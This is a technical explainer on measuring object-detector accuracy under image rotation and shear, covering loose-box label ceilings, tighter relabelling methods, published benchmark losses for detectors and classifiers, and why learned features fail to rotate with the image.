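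At most angles, the pixels of the rotated image fall between those of the original, so the software has to blend neighbouring pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the default in Albumentations, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which softens fine texture. Cubic and Lanczos interpolation use more pixels and keep more detail. With any method, it's best to resample only once, by combining the rotation and any resizing in one matrix and applying it to the full-resolution original. Horizontal shear blends pixels only along rows, and quarter turns need no blending.

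Masks need different treatment because averaging two class numbers can produce the number of a third class. Iglovikov recommends nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest value. Most of COCO's outlines are polygons, so a tester can avoid the problem by multiplying each polygon's corner points by the transformation matrix.

### Where the loose box comes from

When the only label is an upright box of width w and height h, the usual method is to rotate the box's four corners with the image and draw a new upright box around them. Kalra and colleagues call this loose box the "largest box".

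The centre of the box simply moves with the image, so it can serve as the origin, with the corners at (±w/2, ±h/2). Rotation by θ sends a point's x-coordinate to x cos θ − y sin θ. For angles between 0° and 90°, this is largest at the corner (w/2, −h/2), where it equals (w cos θ + h sin θ)/2. The loose box is twice as wide as that, and the same argument gives its height:

$$W_{\text{loose}}=w\cos\theta+h\sin\theta,\qquad H_{\text{loose}}=w\sin\theta+h\cos\theta$$

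For other angles, the formulas need the absolute values of the sine and cosine. Horizontal shear sends x to x + ky and leaves y alone, so

$$W_{\text{loose}}=w+|k|\,h,\qquad H_{\text{loose}}=h$$

If a box of 200 × 60 pixels is rotated by 30°, the axis-aligned box around its corners measures 203 × 152 pixels and has 2.6 times the area. For a w × h box rotated by θ, the area grows by a factor of 1 + ½(w/h + h/w) sin 2θ. At a given angle this factor is smallest for square boxes, and for a given box it is largest at 45°.

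Many programs store a box as its top-left and bottom-right corners. Shearing only those two corners gives the right box when the shear factor k is positive, but when k is negative it gives a width of w − |k|h instead of w + |k|h. Kathuria avoids this error by mirroring the image, shearing it the other way and mirroring it back. Transforming all four corners also works.

The loose box became popular because it always contains the object. But average precision (AP) depends on intersection over union (IoU), and a box that contains an object can still have a low IoU with the object's true box. Kalra and colleagues found the method in most major code libraries, and it's still the default in Albumentations. They also cite the fast.ai course's advice to rotate training images by no more than 3°, because the boxes become too big beyond that.

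Shibata and colleagues measured the looseness on COCO as the share of the loose box that the object's mask covers. This share stays the same only at multiples of 90° and drops sharply in between. The area formula implies that at 45° the loose box has at least twice the area of the original, so the share is at most half its original value.

### The label ceiling

How far the loose box is from the true box depends on the object's shape. An ellipse that touches all four sides of the original box is a reasonable model of a rounded object. Its points are (½w cos t, ½h sin t), where t runs over the full circle. After a rotation, their x-coordinates are ½(w cos θ cos t − h sin θ sin t). An expression of the form a cos t − b sin t has a maximum of √(a² + b²), so the true box around the rotated ellipse has

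$$W_{\text{true}}=\sqrt{w^2\cos^2\theta+h^2\sin^2\theta},\qquad H_{\text{true}}=\sqrt{w^2\sin^2\theta+h^2\cos^2\theta}$$

Under horizontal shear, the width is √(w² + k²h²) and the height stays h.

For a round object, w = h. The true box doesn't change under rotation, while each side of the loose box grows by the factor cos θ + sin θ. The two boxes share a centre and the true one lies inside the loose one, so their IoU is the ratio of their areas:

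$$\text{IoU}_{\text{rotation}}=\frac{1}{(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2}=\frac{1}{1+\sin 2\theta},\qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{shear}}=\frac{\sqrt{1+k^2}}{1+|k|}$$

This limits the score of a perfect detector. The label ceiling is the highest score that a perfect detector could get against the labels in use. For a test set of round objects, it is the share of COCO's ten thresholds that lie at or below the IoU:

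| Transformation | IoU of loose and true box | COCO mAP of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 3° | 0.905 | 0.9 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.745 | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 20° | 0.609 | 0.3 |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.536 | 0.1 |
| Shear, k = 0.2 | 0.850 | 0.7 |
| Shear, k = 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.5 |

The IoU at k = 0.2 is 0.8498 before rounding, so it just misses the 0.85 threshold. AP50 would be perfect in every row, but AP75 would be zero in the second, third, fourth and last rows. A retention of 50% at a 10° rotation could therefore mean that the detector lost half its ability or none of it.

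Rotation degrades the labels more than shear does. For round objects, the IoU falls to 0.5 under a 45° rotation, while its minimum under shear is 0.707, at k = 1. Tall objects reach that minimum at a smaller k. A standing figure three times as high as it is wide has an IoU of 0.73 at k = 0.2, because the shear moves its head far relative to its feet.

Real objects aren't ellipses, and Kalra and colleagues measured how accurate the labels themselves are. They scored the loose boxes as if they were detections, all with the same confidence, and did the same for boxes drawn around the ellipse:

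| Rotation | AP50, loose boxes | AP50, ellipse boxes | AP75, loose boxes | AP75, ellipse boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 98.2 | 99.6 | 59.2 | 86.8 |
| 20° | 93.8 | 98.6 | 25.6 | 56.2 |
| 30° | 86.3 | 97.0 | 19.9 | 47.2 |
| 40° | 82.9 | 96.5 | 17.3 | 46.5 |

IoU is symmetric, so each figure is also roughly the highest score a perfect detector could get against the loose boxes if it gave every box the same confidence. The loose boxes score higher at AP75 and lower at AP50 than they would on a test set of balls. Televisions and buses nearly fill their original boxes, so a loose box fits them well, but it can fit a thin diagonal object much worse than it fits a ball.

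These AP figures are lower than the share of labels that pass the IoU threshold. When all confidences are equal, the bad boxes are spread evenly through the ranking, so they reduce precision as well as recall. If a share p of the labels passes, AP is roughly p². An AP75 of 17.3 therefore suggests that at 40°, about 40% of the loose boxes reach an IoU of 0.75.

### Getting better boxes

If the data include a mask for each object, as COCO's do, you can compute the new boxes without assuming anything about the object's shape. For COCO-Rot, Shibata and colleagues describe in their supplementary material how they rotate each mask by the same random angle as its image and fit a tight box to the result. COCO-Rot has about 118,000 training and 5,000 validation images. Kalra and colleagues also used masks to make the boxes for their 0° to 40° test set.

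Masks introduce smaller errors through rounding. COCO's original boxes come from its polygons and have fractional coordinates, while boxes fitted to the pixels of a rotated mask usually have whole-number coordinates. In *Can we trust bounding box annotations for object detection?*, Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung measured the effect of rounding alone on unrotated COCO boxes. They expanded each box to the nearest whole pixels and scored an ideal detector against the expanded boxes. The mAP was 100 for large objects, 97.7 for medium ones and 82.4 for small ones. A tester who uses COCO's own boxes for the clean score and rounded boxes for the rotated score would count this difference as a loss from rotation.

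Hand-drawn boxes differ from masks by much more. Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues matched 6,909 hand-drawn boxes to masks in PASCAL VOC 2012. An annotator might draw a box around a cat's body while the mask includes the tail, or guess the hidden part of a bicycle that the mask leaves out. For about 15% of the bottles, the hand-drawn box and the box from the mask had an IoU below 0.5. Scored against the hand-drawn boxes, an ideal detector that followed the masks would lose about 4% of its AP50 and over 22% of its COCO-style mAP, even on upright images. Using boxes from masks for the upright images as well removes this mismatch.

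**Generated outlines.** Many datasets have only boxes, but a segmentation model can supply the masks. *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization* (2026) prompts a model from the Segment Anything family with each upright box, then fits the smallest tilted rectangle around the resulting mask. If the model finds no usable mask, the program keeps the original box. This never happened for the 274,190 boxes in the released data, but vehicles seen from above are easy to segment. Testers working with crowded indoor scenes should expect failures and check a sample by hand.

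**Ellipse boxes.** Without masks, the ellipse formulas above give a better guess than the loose box. Kalra and colleagues found the ellipse by searching for the shape that gives the highest average IoU with the true boxes of plausible objects. They generated random shapes that touch each side of the original box once, rotated them, and optimized a shape that started as the full box. The result was the ellipse, with an average IoU of 72.9%, compared with 60.8% for the loose box. Using real COCO outlines instead of random shapes gave nearly the same result.

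Albumentations offers the ellipse as an option, but its average IoU of 72.9% is below the 0.75 threshold, and its AP75 ceiling of 47.2 at 30° is too low for a test set. For rectangular objects, the ellipse box is worse than the loose box. When a square picture frame is turned by 30°, its loose box has an IoU of 1 with the correct box, while its ellipse box has an IoU of only 0.536. These results are reversed for a ball. Ellipse boxes suit training better than testing, though a tester with no other option can still use them to report AP50.

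**Oriented boxes.** An oriented box rotates with the image, so the rotated label is as accurate as the original. This only helps with detectors that return oriented boxes, and it fails under shear, which turns a tilted rectangle into a parallelogram. To score an ordinary detector, *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) converts each oriented box to an upright one by taking the smallest and largest coordinates of its four corners. This is the loose-box method, but it starts from a tight tilted rectangle. Cars seen from above almost fill their oriented boxes, so the result should be close to the true box. For round storage tanks, the error would be as large as in the table.

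Running the detector on the rotated image and turning its boxes back to compare them with the original labels doesn't avoid the problem. A perfect box around a ball becomes a tilted square when turned back by θ, and the upright box around that square has an IoU of 1/(1 + sin 2θ) with the label, as before. Shibata and colleagues plotted the looseness for this method too, assuming perfect predictions, and found the same pattern. Keeping the square tilted and computing its overlap with the label directly is better, but the IoU for a ball is still only 0.707 at 45°.

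Some published test sets have loose boxes. For PASCAL VOC-Rot, Shibata and colleagues rotated the photographs together with the original boxes, and they say the boxes are loose because the dataset has no masks. The training set has the same kind of boxes, so a detector could score well by learning to draw loose boxes, while one that drew tight boxes would lose points. However, 2,913 images of VOC 2012 have masks, according to Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues, so a small version with tight boxes is possible.

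### Matching a shear to a rotation

Comparing a detector's loss under shear with its loss under rotation requires some notion of equal severity. Every shear is a stretch followed by a turn. The stretch lengthens the picture by a factor s₁ in one direction and shortens it by s₂ at right angles to that. Shear preserves area, so s₁s₂ = 1. The sum of the squares of the matrix's entries, which a turn doesn't change, gives s₁² + s₂² = 2 + k². Subtracting 2s₁s₂ from both sides leaves (s₁ − s₂)² = k², so the two factors differ by exactly |k|:

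$$s_{1,2}=\frac{\sqrt{k^2+4}\pm|k|}{2},\qquad \text{angle of turn}=\arctan\frac{|k|}{2}$$

A shear of k = 0.5 stretches the picture by 28% in one direction, shrinks it by 22% in the other and turns it by about 14°. At k = 0.2, the stretch and shrinkage are each about 10% and the turn is about 6°. Testing the detector on pictures rotated by 14° without shear as well gives a rough idea of how much of the drop in accuracy at k = 0.5 comes from the change of shape.

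Other measures match shear and rotation severities differently. A shear of 0.5 loosens a round object's box as much as a 10° rotation, but it moves the pixels of a square image about as far, in root-mean-square distance, as a 20° rotation. A claim that a detector handles shear better than rotation therefore means little unless the tester states which severities they paired and why.

### Checking the test set

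Quarter turns are the most useful check. They don't blend pixels or loosen the boxes, and they leave no blank corners if the canvas turns too, so almost all of the accuracy lost at 90° comes from orientation. They also expose errors in the code, because at 90°, 180° and 270° the box computed from the rotated corners should match the box computed from the rotated mask to within a pixel. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a wrong sign, a wrong centre of rotation or swapped width and height.

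A rotate-and-return test estimates how much blur from resampling hurts a detector. The tester rotates each photograph by 30° on an enlarged canvas, rotates it back, crops it to the original frame and scores the detector's output against the original labels. The picture is upright again but has been resampled twice, so the drop in score should overstate the effect of blur from a single rotation. If a detector loses 1 point in this test and 15 on the rotated set, blur explains little of the second loss. The same test works for shear, with factors k and −k.

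The label ceiling of a finished test set is also easy to measure. The tester takes the boxes from the masks, gives each its correct class and a confidence of 1, and scores them as detections against the test labels. If the score is clearly below 100, no detector can avoid the shortfall. Running this check at each angle takes minutes, and it would have revealed the problem with loose boxes in any of the libraries that use them.

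The NRTK demonstration uses no human labels. It treats the detector's own boxes on the unrotated image as the correct answers, so the clean score is close to 1. The score measures consistency, so an object that the detector misses in both versions does not lower it, and a false alarm on the clean image becomes something the detector must find again. These boxes also have no outlines, so rotating them again means choosing between loose boxes and ellipses. The reference is one drone photograph with 15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and 1 motorcycle, so if each class counts equally, missing the motorcycle alone would lower the score by a quarter.

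## How much detectors lose under rotation and shear

When Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated one object in a photograph without changing the rest, five detectors lost an average of 43% of their AP50 on that object. Tilting a whole photograph by a few degrees reduces accuracy much less. RetinaNet, an older detector, lost 4% of its mean average precision (mAP) at a tilt of 10° and 26% at 30°. The loss depends on the angle, the training data and whether the scene turns with the object. None of the detector tests in this section includes a sheared image.

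### One object turned in place

In tests published in June 2026, Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated one object by 45°, 90°, 180° and 270° in each of the 1,582 photographs that passed their filter, and filled the hole with LaMa, a network that removes objects from pictures. They then computed AP50 on the rotated objects alone and divided it by the AP50 on the same objects before rotation.

The five detectors cover the main designs. Faster R-CNN, from 2015, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. YOLO26, tested in its medium size, finds all objects in one pass. Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR use transformers, networks in which distant parts of an image can influence each other. The table also gives results for the shifted objects used as a control.

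| Detector | Share of clean AP50 kept, rotated object | Share of clean AP50 kept, shifted object | Change in missed objects, rotated | Change in number of boxes, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-FINE | 0.62 | 0.95 | +87% | −21% |
| YOLO26 | 0.61 | 1.02 | +87% | −29% |
| RF-DETR | 0.56 | 0.93 | +84% | −35% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.53 | 0.93 | +62% | −41% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.89 | +147% | −24% |
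| Mean | 0.57 | 0.94 | +93.5% | −30% |

The best detector lost 38% and the worst 49%, so a newer design helps only a little. The gap between D-FINE and Faster R-CNN is probably real, but 1,582 objects are too few to rank D-FINE above YOLO26. Rotation lowered the score more than any other change to the object, including shrinking it. Enlarging the object raised the score by 5%.

The percentage rise in missed objects is an unreliable way to rank the detectors. Faster R-CNN's misses rose by 147% and Deformable DETR's by 62%, yet the two kept nearly the same share of AP50. Faster R-CNN may have missed fewer objects to begin with, so that each extra miss counted for a larger percentage. False alarms rose by only 6% on average.

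The scores fell sharply at 45° and 90°, partly recovered near 180° and fell again toward 270°. Rotations of 90° and 270° are quarter turns in opposite directions, so both lay a standing object on its side.

Zlotnikov and colleagues average AP50 over these angles with the trapezoidal rule, which gives an angle more weight the further it lies from its neighbours. The 45° angle gets 10% of the weight, 90° gets 30%, 180° gets 40% and 270° gets 20%. The 0.57 therefore depends heavily on upside-down objects, which few cameras capture, and it doesn't cover any tilt below 45°. The figures for missed objects are plain averages.

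### What else could cause part of that loss

The shifted objects control for the traces of cutting and pasting, but not for the blur from resampling, which affects only the 45° turn.

If the test set has loose boxes, they could also lower the score at 45°, though not at the other three angles.

Changed context is harder to rule out. An upside-down sheep in an upright meadow has both an unusual appearance and an unusual relation to the ground, and the rotated-object test measures the two effects together. Rotating the whole photograph by the same angles would preserve the sheep's relation to the meadow and help separate the effects, but Zlotnikov and colleagues changed only one object at a time.

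The loss probably looks larger than it is because Zlotnikov and colleagues discarded detections with confidence below 0.25 before computing AP50. Rotated objects that a detector found with lower confidence therefore counted as missed.

The loss is much smaller when the score covers every object in the photograph. By that measure, the five detectors kept between 92% and 94% of their clean AP50, and missed objects rose by 8% on average. The two results are consistent, since a 43% loss on one object in seven would lower the overall score by roughly 6%.

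### Training on rotated objects

Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained YOLO26 on COCO plus about 11,000 photographs, roughly 9% of the training set, in which they had rotated one object. On 990 held-out photographs, the share of AP50 that the detector kept under rotation rose from 0.59 to 0.82. Adding photographs with shrunken, enlarged or shifted objects, or with new backgrounds, raised it only to between 0.60 and 0.66.

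The training and test photographs used the same four angles, so this result doesn't show how the retrained detector would handle an object turned by 30° or 120°. Still, retraining cut the loss by more than half with a modest amount of extra data, which suggests that much of the loss came from how rarely tilted objects appeared in the original training photographs, not from a fixed limit of the network.

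The retrained detector also did slightly better on unmodified photographs, where its AP50 rose from 0.877 to 0.899. These scores are far above YOLO26's usual results on COCO because the test counts one object per photograph. For all nine versions that Zlotnikov and colleagues trained, the AP50 on unmodified photographs and the number of misses per photograph add up to exactly 1. The score therefore behaves like recall, the share of objects found, with little or no penalty for false alarms, and isn't comparable to an ordinary AP50.

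### Whole photographs tilted by up to 30 degrees

Small tilts of the whole picture are closer to what a hand-held camera produces. The most detailed figures come from *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (2021). Kalra and colleagues trained RetinaNet, a one-stage detector from 2017, in several ways and tested each version on rotated COCO validation images. The test boxes are tight, and each column in the table may cover a 10° range of tilts.

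| Training photographs and boxes | mAP at 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | Share kept at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright only | 39.26 | 37.54 | 33.68 | 29.19 | 74% |
| Rotated, loose boxes | 35.20 | 28.37 | 22.34 | 18.47 | 52% |
| Rotated, ellipse boxes | 38.21 | 36.83 | 33.59 | 29.95 | 78% |
| Rotated, ellipse boxes and modified loss | 39.33 | 38.31 | 36.00 | 32.72 | 83% |
| Rotated, boxes from masks | 39.66 | 39.17 | 37.24 | 34.08 | 86% |

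The first row is the best estimate of what an ordinary detector loses. RetinaNet lost 1.7 points between 0° and 10°, 3.9 between 10° and 20°, and 4.5 between 20° and 30°. Testing only at 5° or 10° would therefore make the detector look almost unaffected by rotation. Kalra and colleagues report similar results for Faster R-CNN.

This loss comes mostly from objects that the detector no longer finds or ranks well, and only slightly from badly fitting boxes. At 30°, the upright-trained RetinaNet kept 76% of its AP50 (45.37 of 59.68) and 73% of its AP75 (30.39 of 41.69). If its boxes had only become less precise, AP75 would have fallen by a much larger percentage than AP50.

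At 30°, the version that learned from loose boxes kept 79% of its AP50 but only 30% of its AP75. Its AP50 of 46.30 was slightly higher than the upright-trained version's, but its AP75 was only 10.91, compared with 30.39 for the upright-trained version. It found about as many objects but drew the boxes too large, like those in its training labels. Someone who saw only the fall in mAP from 35.20 to 18.47 might conclude that the detector can't recognize tilted objects.

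Training on loose boxes also lowered scores on upright photographs, by about 4 points on COCO and from 48.53 to 37.49 on a dataset of transparent objects in bins. Even boxes drawn at random from those that could be correct were better training labels than loose ones, and gave an mAP of 28.33 at 30°.

Compared with training on upright photographs only, ellipse boxes alone did slightly worse up to 20° and only 0.8 points better at 30°. Most of the gain came from a change to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. Normally, any mismatch between the predicted box and the label adds to the loss. Kalra and colleagues removed this penalty when the boxes overlapped by more than a set limit, which falls from an IoU of 1 for upright photographs to 0.5 for photographs rotated by 10° or more. The detector can then ignore small errors in uncertain labels and rely on what it learned from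 nearly upright photographs.

Even with accurate boxes from masks, RetinaNet lost 14% at 30°. The training angles may explain part of this. Kalra and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution centred on upright with a standard deviation of 15°, so only about 5% of the training photographs were tilted by more than 30°. Rotating a photograph also cuts off objects near its corners, and training cannot restore the missing parts.

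### Whole photographs at any angle

Shibata and colleagues used COCO-Rot to test detectors on rotations through the full 360 degrees. A Faster R-CNN whose detection head was trained on ordinary COCO photographs reached an mAP of 15.8, an AP50 of 26.2 and an AP75 of 16.5. The head is the last part of the network and turns image features into boxes and labels. Retraining it on rotated photographs raised the mAP to 24.6, even though the backbone, which extracts the features, stayed frozen.

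Shibata and colleagues don't report an upright score for the same network, so its retention can't be calculated from the 15.8. Dividing 15.8 by the upright RetinaNet's 39.26 would be meaningless because the two networks had different training schedules.

Large tilts seem to cause much of the loss. Shibata and colleagues ran the upright-trained detector on each photograph at all four quarter turns and merged the boxes, which raised the mAP from 15.8 to 24.7 without retraining. However a photograph is tilted, one of the four versions is within 45° of upright. Most of the gain probably comes from the three quarters of photographs in COCO-Rot that are tilted by more than 45°.

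They also plotted mAP against angles from −180° to 180° in an experiment that isolates the backbone. They rotated the photograph, extracted its features, and turned the feature map back upright before passing it to the head, so the head saw the objects in their usual places. The mAP still fell steeply away from upright for both a convolutional backbone (ResNet-50) and a transformer backbone (Swin-T), because neither extracted the same features from a tilted photograph as from an upright one.

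Shibata and colleagues flattened the curve by combining the features from several rotated copies of each photograph before passing them to the head. Five copies within 45° of upright raised the curve over a wide range around 0°, and sixteen copies spread around the circle raised the average over all angles. With sixteen copies and a head trained on rotated photographs, Faster R-CNN reached an mAP of 30.0, but it ran at about an eighth of its original speed.

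The older detectors differed little from one another. With heads trained on rotated photographs, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and three other convolutional detectors scored between 24.1 and 26.6. Deformable DETR scored 35.9, but it also trained for 50 rounds instead of 12 and with more varied images, so its lead can't be credited to the design alone. In the tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, a Deformable DETR without this training kept a smaller share of its clean score than three of the other four detectors. The two studies measured different things, the score on rotated photographs and the share of the clean score kept, and they used different versions of the model.

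### How the losses compare with those of classifiers

Image classifiers also lose accuracy on rotated images. Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, rotated the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured each network's top-1 accuracy. The table gives the loss in percentage points for two convolutional networks and a transformer, ViT-B/16.

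| Clockwise rotation | ResNet-50 (upright accuracy 76.1) | ResNet-152 (78.3) | ViT-B/16 (76.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10° | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 25° | 6.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| 45° | 15.3 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| 90° | 26.4 | 24.9 | 30.0 |

Rotation in three dimensions can do more harm. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny rendered 17 detailed 3D models, such as a tank and a cannon, against two fitting backgrounds and a plain grey one. They turned each object about one of three axes and tested 38 classifiers on the 27,540 resulting images. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower than on images of the same objects within 10° of upright, and 29.5 points lower on average. Networks trained on the largest datasets generally lost the least. The smallest loss, 14.5 points, was for an EfficientNet-L2 trained on 300 million images.

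These figures aren't directly comparable with the detectors' losses. A classifier's accuracy and a detector's average precision respond differently to the same mistakes, and only the detector has to place a box. Maheshwari tested rotations only up to 90°, while Abbas and Deny tested the full 360° and included views from above, below and behind, where even a person may not have enough information to name the object. Abbas and Deny also chose only objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time when upright, which left more room for accuracy to fall.

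Accuracy fell less on real photographs of objects from varied viewpoints. Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 images from a collection made by people walking around everyday objects with a camera. Average accuracy was 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects. People walking around a chair rarely see it upside down, so this collection contains fewer of the poses that confuse networks.

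Classification and detection are most comparable under small rotations of the whole image. At 10°, ResNet-152 kept 98% of its accuracy and the upright-trained RetinaNet kept 96% of its mAP. At 25°, ResNet-152 kept 94%, while RetinaNet kept 86% at 20° and 74% at 30°. Detection therefore seems to lose more accuracy than classification from the same rotation, but the images also differ. ImageNet pictures usually show one large object near the centre, while COCO photographs contain many small objects near the edges.

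Abbas and Deny tested classifiers by turning either the object alone or the whole image. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, presumably because they could still use it to guess the object. The strongest networks did better when the background turned too, and better still when it was plain grey. If detectors follow the same pattern, turning a single object would overstate how much a strong detector loses when the camera tilts, and understate how much a weak one loses. None of these studies made that comparison on detectors.

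### What is known about shear

Kalra et al., Shibata et al. and Zlotnikov et al. did not test detectors under shear. Shibata et al. say their method of combining features would work for any geometric transformation, but they tested it only on rotation. Maheshwari's classifier tests include shifts, scale changes, noise and flips, but not shear. Any figure for how much a detector loses under shear must therefore be an estimate.

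The rotation results partly explain the loss under shear, because a shear combines a stretch with a turn. At a shear factor of 0.5, the turn is about 14°. The upright-trained RetinaNet lost 4% of its mAP at 10° of rotation and 14% at 20°, so it should lose roughly 8% from the turn alone. At a shear factor of 0.2, the turn is about 6° and should reduce mAP by around 2%.

The effect of the stretch is much less certain. ResNet-152 lost 1.4 points of accuracy when Maheshwari shrank whole images to 80% of their size, and 2.3 points when he enlarged them by 30%. Unlike shear, those changes keep an object's proportions, so a network that relies on shape could lose considerably more under shear.

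Abbas and Deny found a rule that may help combine the effects of the turn and the stretch. When they both turned and rescaled an object, most networks' accuracy was close to the product of their accuracies under each change alone. If this rule for classifiers also held for detectors, one that kept 92% of its score after the turn and 95% after the stretch would keep about 87% under the shear. The 95% is only an illustration.

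Tests on slanted views are related to shear because turning a flat object away from the camera squeezes its image. Abbas and Deny found that most classifiers did slightly worse when an object turned out of the picture plane than when it turned within it. But turning a solid object out of the plane also reveals some sides and hides others, which shear doesn't do.

Training on sheared images may reduce the drop in accuracy. EfficientNet-L2, the most robust classifier that Abbas and Deny tested, was trained with random rotations and shears. It did better on unusual poses than SWAG, a family of networks trained with only cropping and flipping on 3.6 billion images, twelve times as many as EfficientNet-L2. The two also differ in design and training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shears contributed.

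### Which detectors the figures cover

The only figures here for current detectors (D-FINE, RF-DETR and YOLO26, all from 2024 or later) are for single objects turned by 45° or more. The studies that tilt whole photographs used detectors from 2021 or earlier. Any estimate of how much a current detector loses at 10° or 20°, the range that matters most for hand-held and vehicle cameras, is therefore a guess based on RetinaNet.

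None of these rotation tests includes open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a user names in text. Zlotnikov and colleagues used one, YOLO-World, but only to count which objects occur in which kinds of scene. These models usually train on much larger and more varied datasets than COCO. The classifier results suggest that this might make them more robust, but the photographs in large web collections are mostly upright too.

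## Why detectors miss rotated and sheared objects

Detectors lose accuracy on rotated objects mostly because of the features they learn. In a network trained on upright photographs, a tilted object produces internal signals that the later layers have not learned to use. Rotation also changes the shape of the correct box and can make an object look out of place in its surroundings. Several experiments help separate these causes for rotation, but the explanation for shear is mostly inference.

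### Why features do not turn with the picture

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same everywhere, so if the picture moves three pixels to the right, the output moves with it and otherwise stays the same.

A convolutional filter isn't guaranteed to respond the same way to an edge after it rotates. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has 1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right. On a patch with two white columns (1) on the left and a black column (0) on the right, it gives 3. After a quarter turn, the patch has two white rows and one black row, and the filter gives 2 − 2 = 0, even though the edge is just as sharp.

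The general rule takes one substitution. Let f be the filter, x the image and R the rotation, so that the turned image has the value x(R⁻¹p) at position p. The layer's output at p is then

$$\sum_q f(q)\,x(R^{-1}p+R^{-1}q)=\sum_{q'} f(Rq')\,x(R^{-1}p+q')$$

Applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same value, at the matching position, as applying the filter rotated the opposite way to the original image. The output therefore rotates with the image only if the filter looks the same after rotation, as a round blob does. A different filter may respond to a rotated edge, but the next layer combines the filters' outputs with fixed weights, so its output changes too.

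Even for shifts, the guarantee is only approximate in real detectors, because most networks repeatedly halve the resolution by skipping positions. Manfredi and Wang blurred the features slightly before each halving, which shrank the gap in AP50 between the best and worst one-pixel shifts from 5.1 to 3.4 points for RetinaNet and from 6.4 to 4.6 for Faster R-CNN.

Transformers have a similar problem with rotation. They cut the image into square patches, apply the same linear map E to each patch and, in the standard design, add a code e for its position. *Eq.Bot* (2026), a paper on robot control, works out what a quarter turn g does to this input. It moves each patch from place i to place σ(i) and also rearranges the pixels inside it, which the paper writes as P. For the features to turn with the image, some fixed rearrangement Q of the feature channels must satisfy both

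$$EP=QE \quad\text{and}\quad e_{\sigma(i)}=Q\,e_i$$

Ordinary training doesn't enforce either condition. When the rotation angle isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, pixels also move from one patch into another, so reordering the patches can't recover the original input.

### What the training photographs cover

A network can still learn to handle rotation if its training images include rotated objects. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), a transformer given 100 rounds of further training on rotated handwritten digits was competitive with several networks designed for rotation.

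Networks trained on ordinary photographs learn to handle the kinds of variation those photographs contain. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) tested AlexNet, an early image classifier, on flipped, shrunken and rotated pictures. Its features needed no correction for left-right flips or halving the size. Far fewer features were invariant to upside-down flips and quarter turns, but applying a learned linear map to the features removed much of the resulting error. The features therefore still held much of the information about the turned object, but in a form the rest of the network could not use.

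Common training recipes do little to correct this. According to *CAppleNet* (2026), a paper on inspecting apples, Ultralytics' YOLO software leaves random rotation off by default. Turning on rotation of up to 15° lowered the apple detector's mAP from 62.7 to 62.3 on images from a fixed camera. A difference that small could be noise, but a developer who tunes on upright images has no reason to keep the setting.

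### Turning the feature map back

Shibata and colleagues turned the feature map back upright before running the unchanged detection head, but mAP still fell steeply for both the convolutional and the transformer backbone. This suggests that the features did more than turn with the image, because otherwise the head would have received almost its usual input.

This result rules out unfamiliar layouts as the cause of the drop, because the head received each object in its usual position. It also rules out loose boxes, because the boxes the head returned were already upright in the original frame.

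Rotating a coarse feature map blurs it, and objects near the corners leave the frame, so these effects account for part of the lost accuracy at most angles. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided both effects in a test on aerial photographs, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*. They found that RTMDet, a convolutional detector, lost accuracy even at multiples of 90°, where rotation loses no information.

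### What the remedies separate

COCO-Rot, the version of COCO rotated by random angles, shows how much different repairs recover. Shibata and colleagues kept the backbone of a Faster R-CNN frozen throughout, and obtained these mAP scores:

| Head trained on | One pass | Four quarter turns, boxes merged | Features pooled over 16 angles | Pooled features and four quarter turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
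| Upright photographs | 15.8 | 24.7 | 21.3 | 26.3 |
| Rotated photographs | 24.6 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Running the upright-trained detector on an image at four quarter turns changes no weights and adds no detail to the image. The 8.9-point gain therefore comes mainly from objects the network could already recognize in a more familiar orientation. Merging several passes tends to help a little on its own, so orientation may explain slightly less than the full gain.

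Retraining the head raised the score by almost the same amount, to 24.6. The backbone still produced features learned from upright photographs, so those features must have contained usable information about tilted objects, as AlexNet's did. The two repairs mostly recover the same losses. Using both gave 27.6, compared with about 33.5 if their gains were independent.

Pooling changes the features themselves. At every point, it keeps the largest value from the realigned feature maps of 16 copies, 22.5° apart:

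$$\hat{x}_k=\max_{\theta}\big(R_{-\theta}F(R_{\theta}x)\big)_k$$

Here F is the backbone, R_θ is a rotation by θ, and k indexes the points of the feature map. Rotating the photograph by 22.5° only reorders the 16 copies, so the pooled features rotate with it, apart from blur and lost corners. Pooling with a retrained head scored 30.0, which is 5.4 points more than retraining alone. That gap measures what the head could not recover from the ordinary features. Adding four quarter turns at test time gained nothing, because the pool already contained them. Pooling also added 3.6 to 5.6 points for the other five detectors that Shibata and colleagues tried.

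However, pooling reached just 21.3 when the head was trained only on upright photographs, so the backbone can't be the only cause. The head has its own filters, and it learned box shapes from upright objects, such as tall boxes for people. Adding photographs rotated by 90 degrees to the head's training raised the score to 26.7, which supports this explanation.

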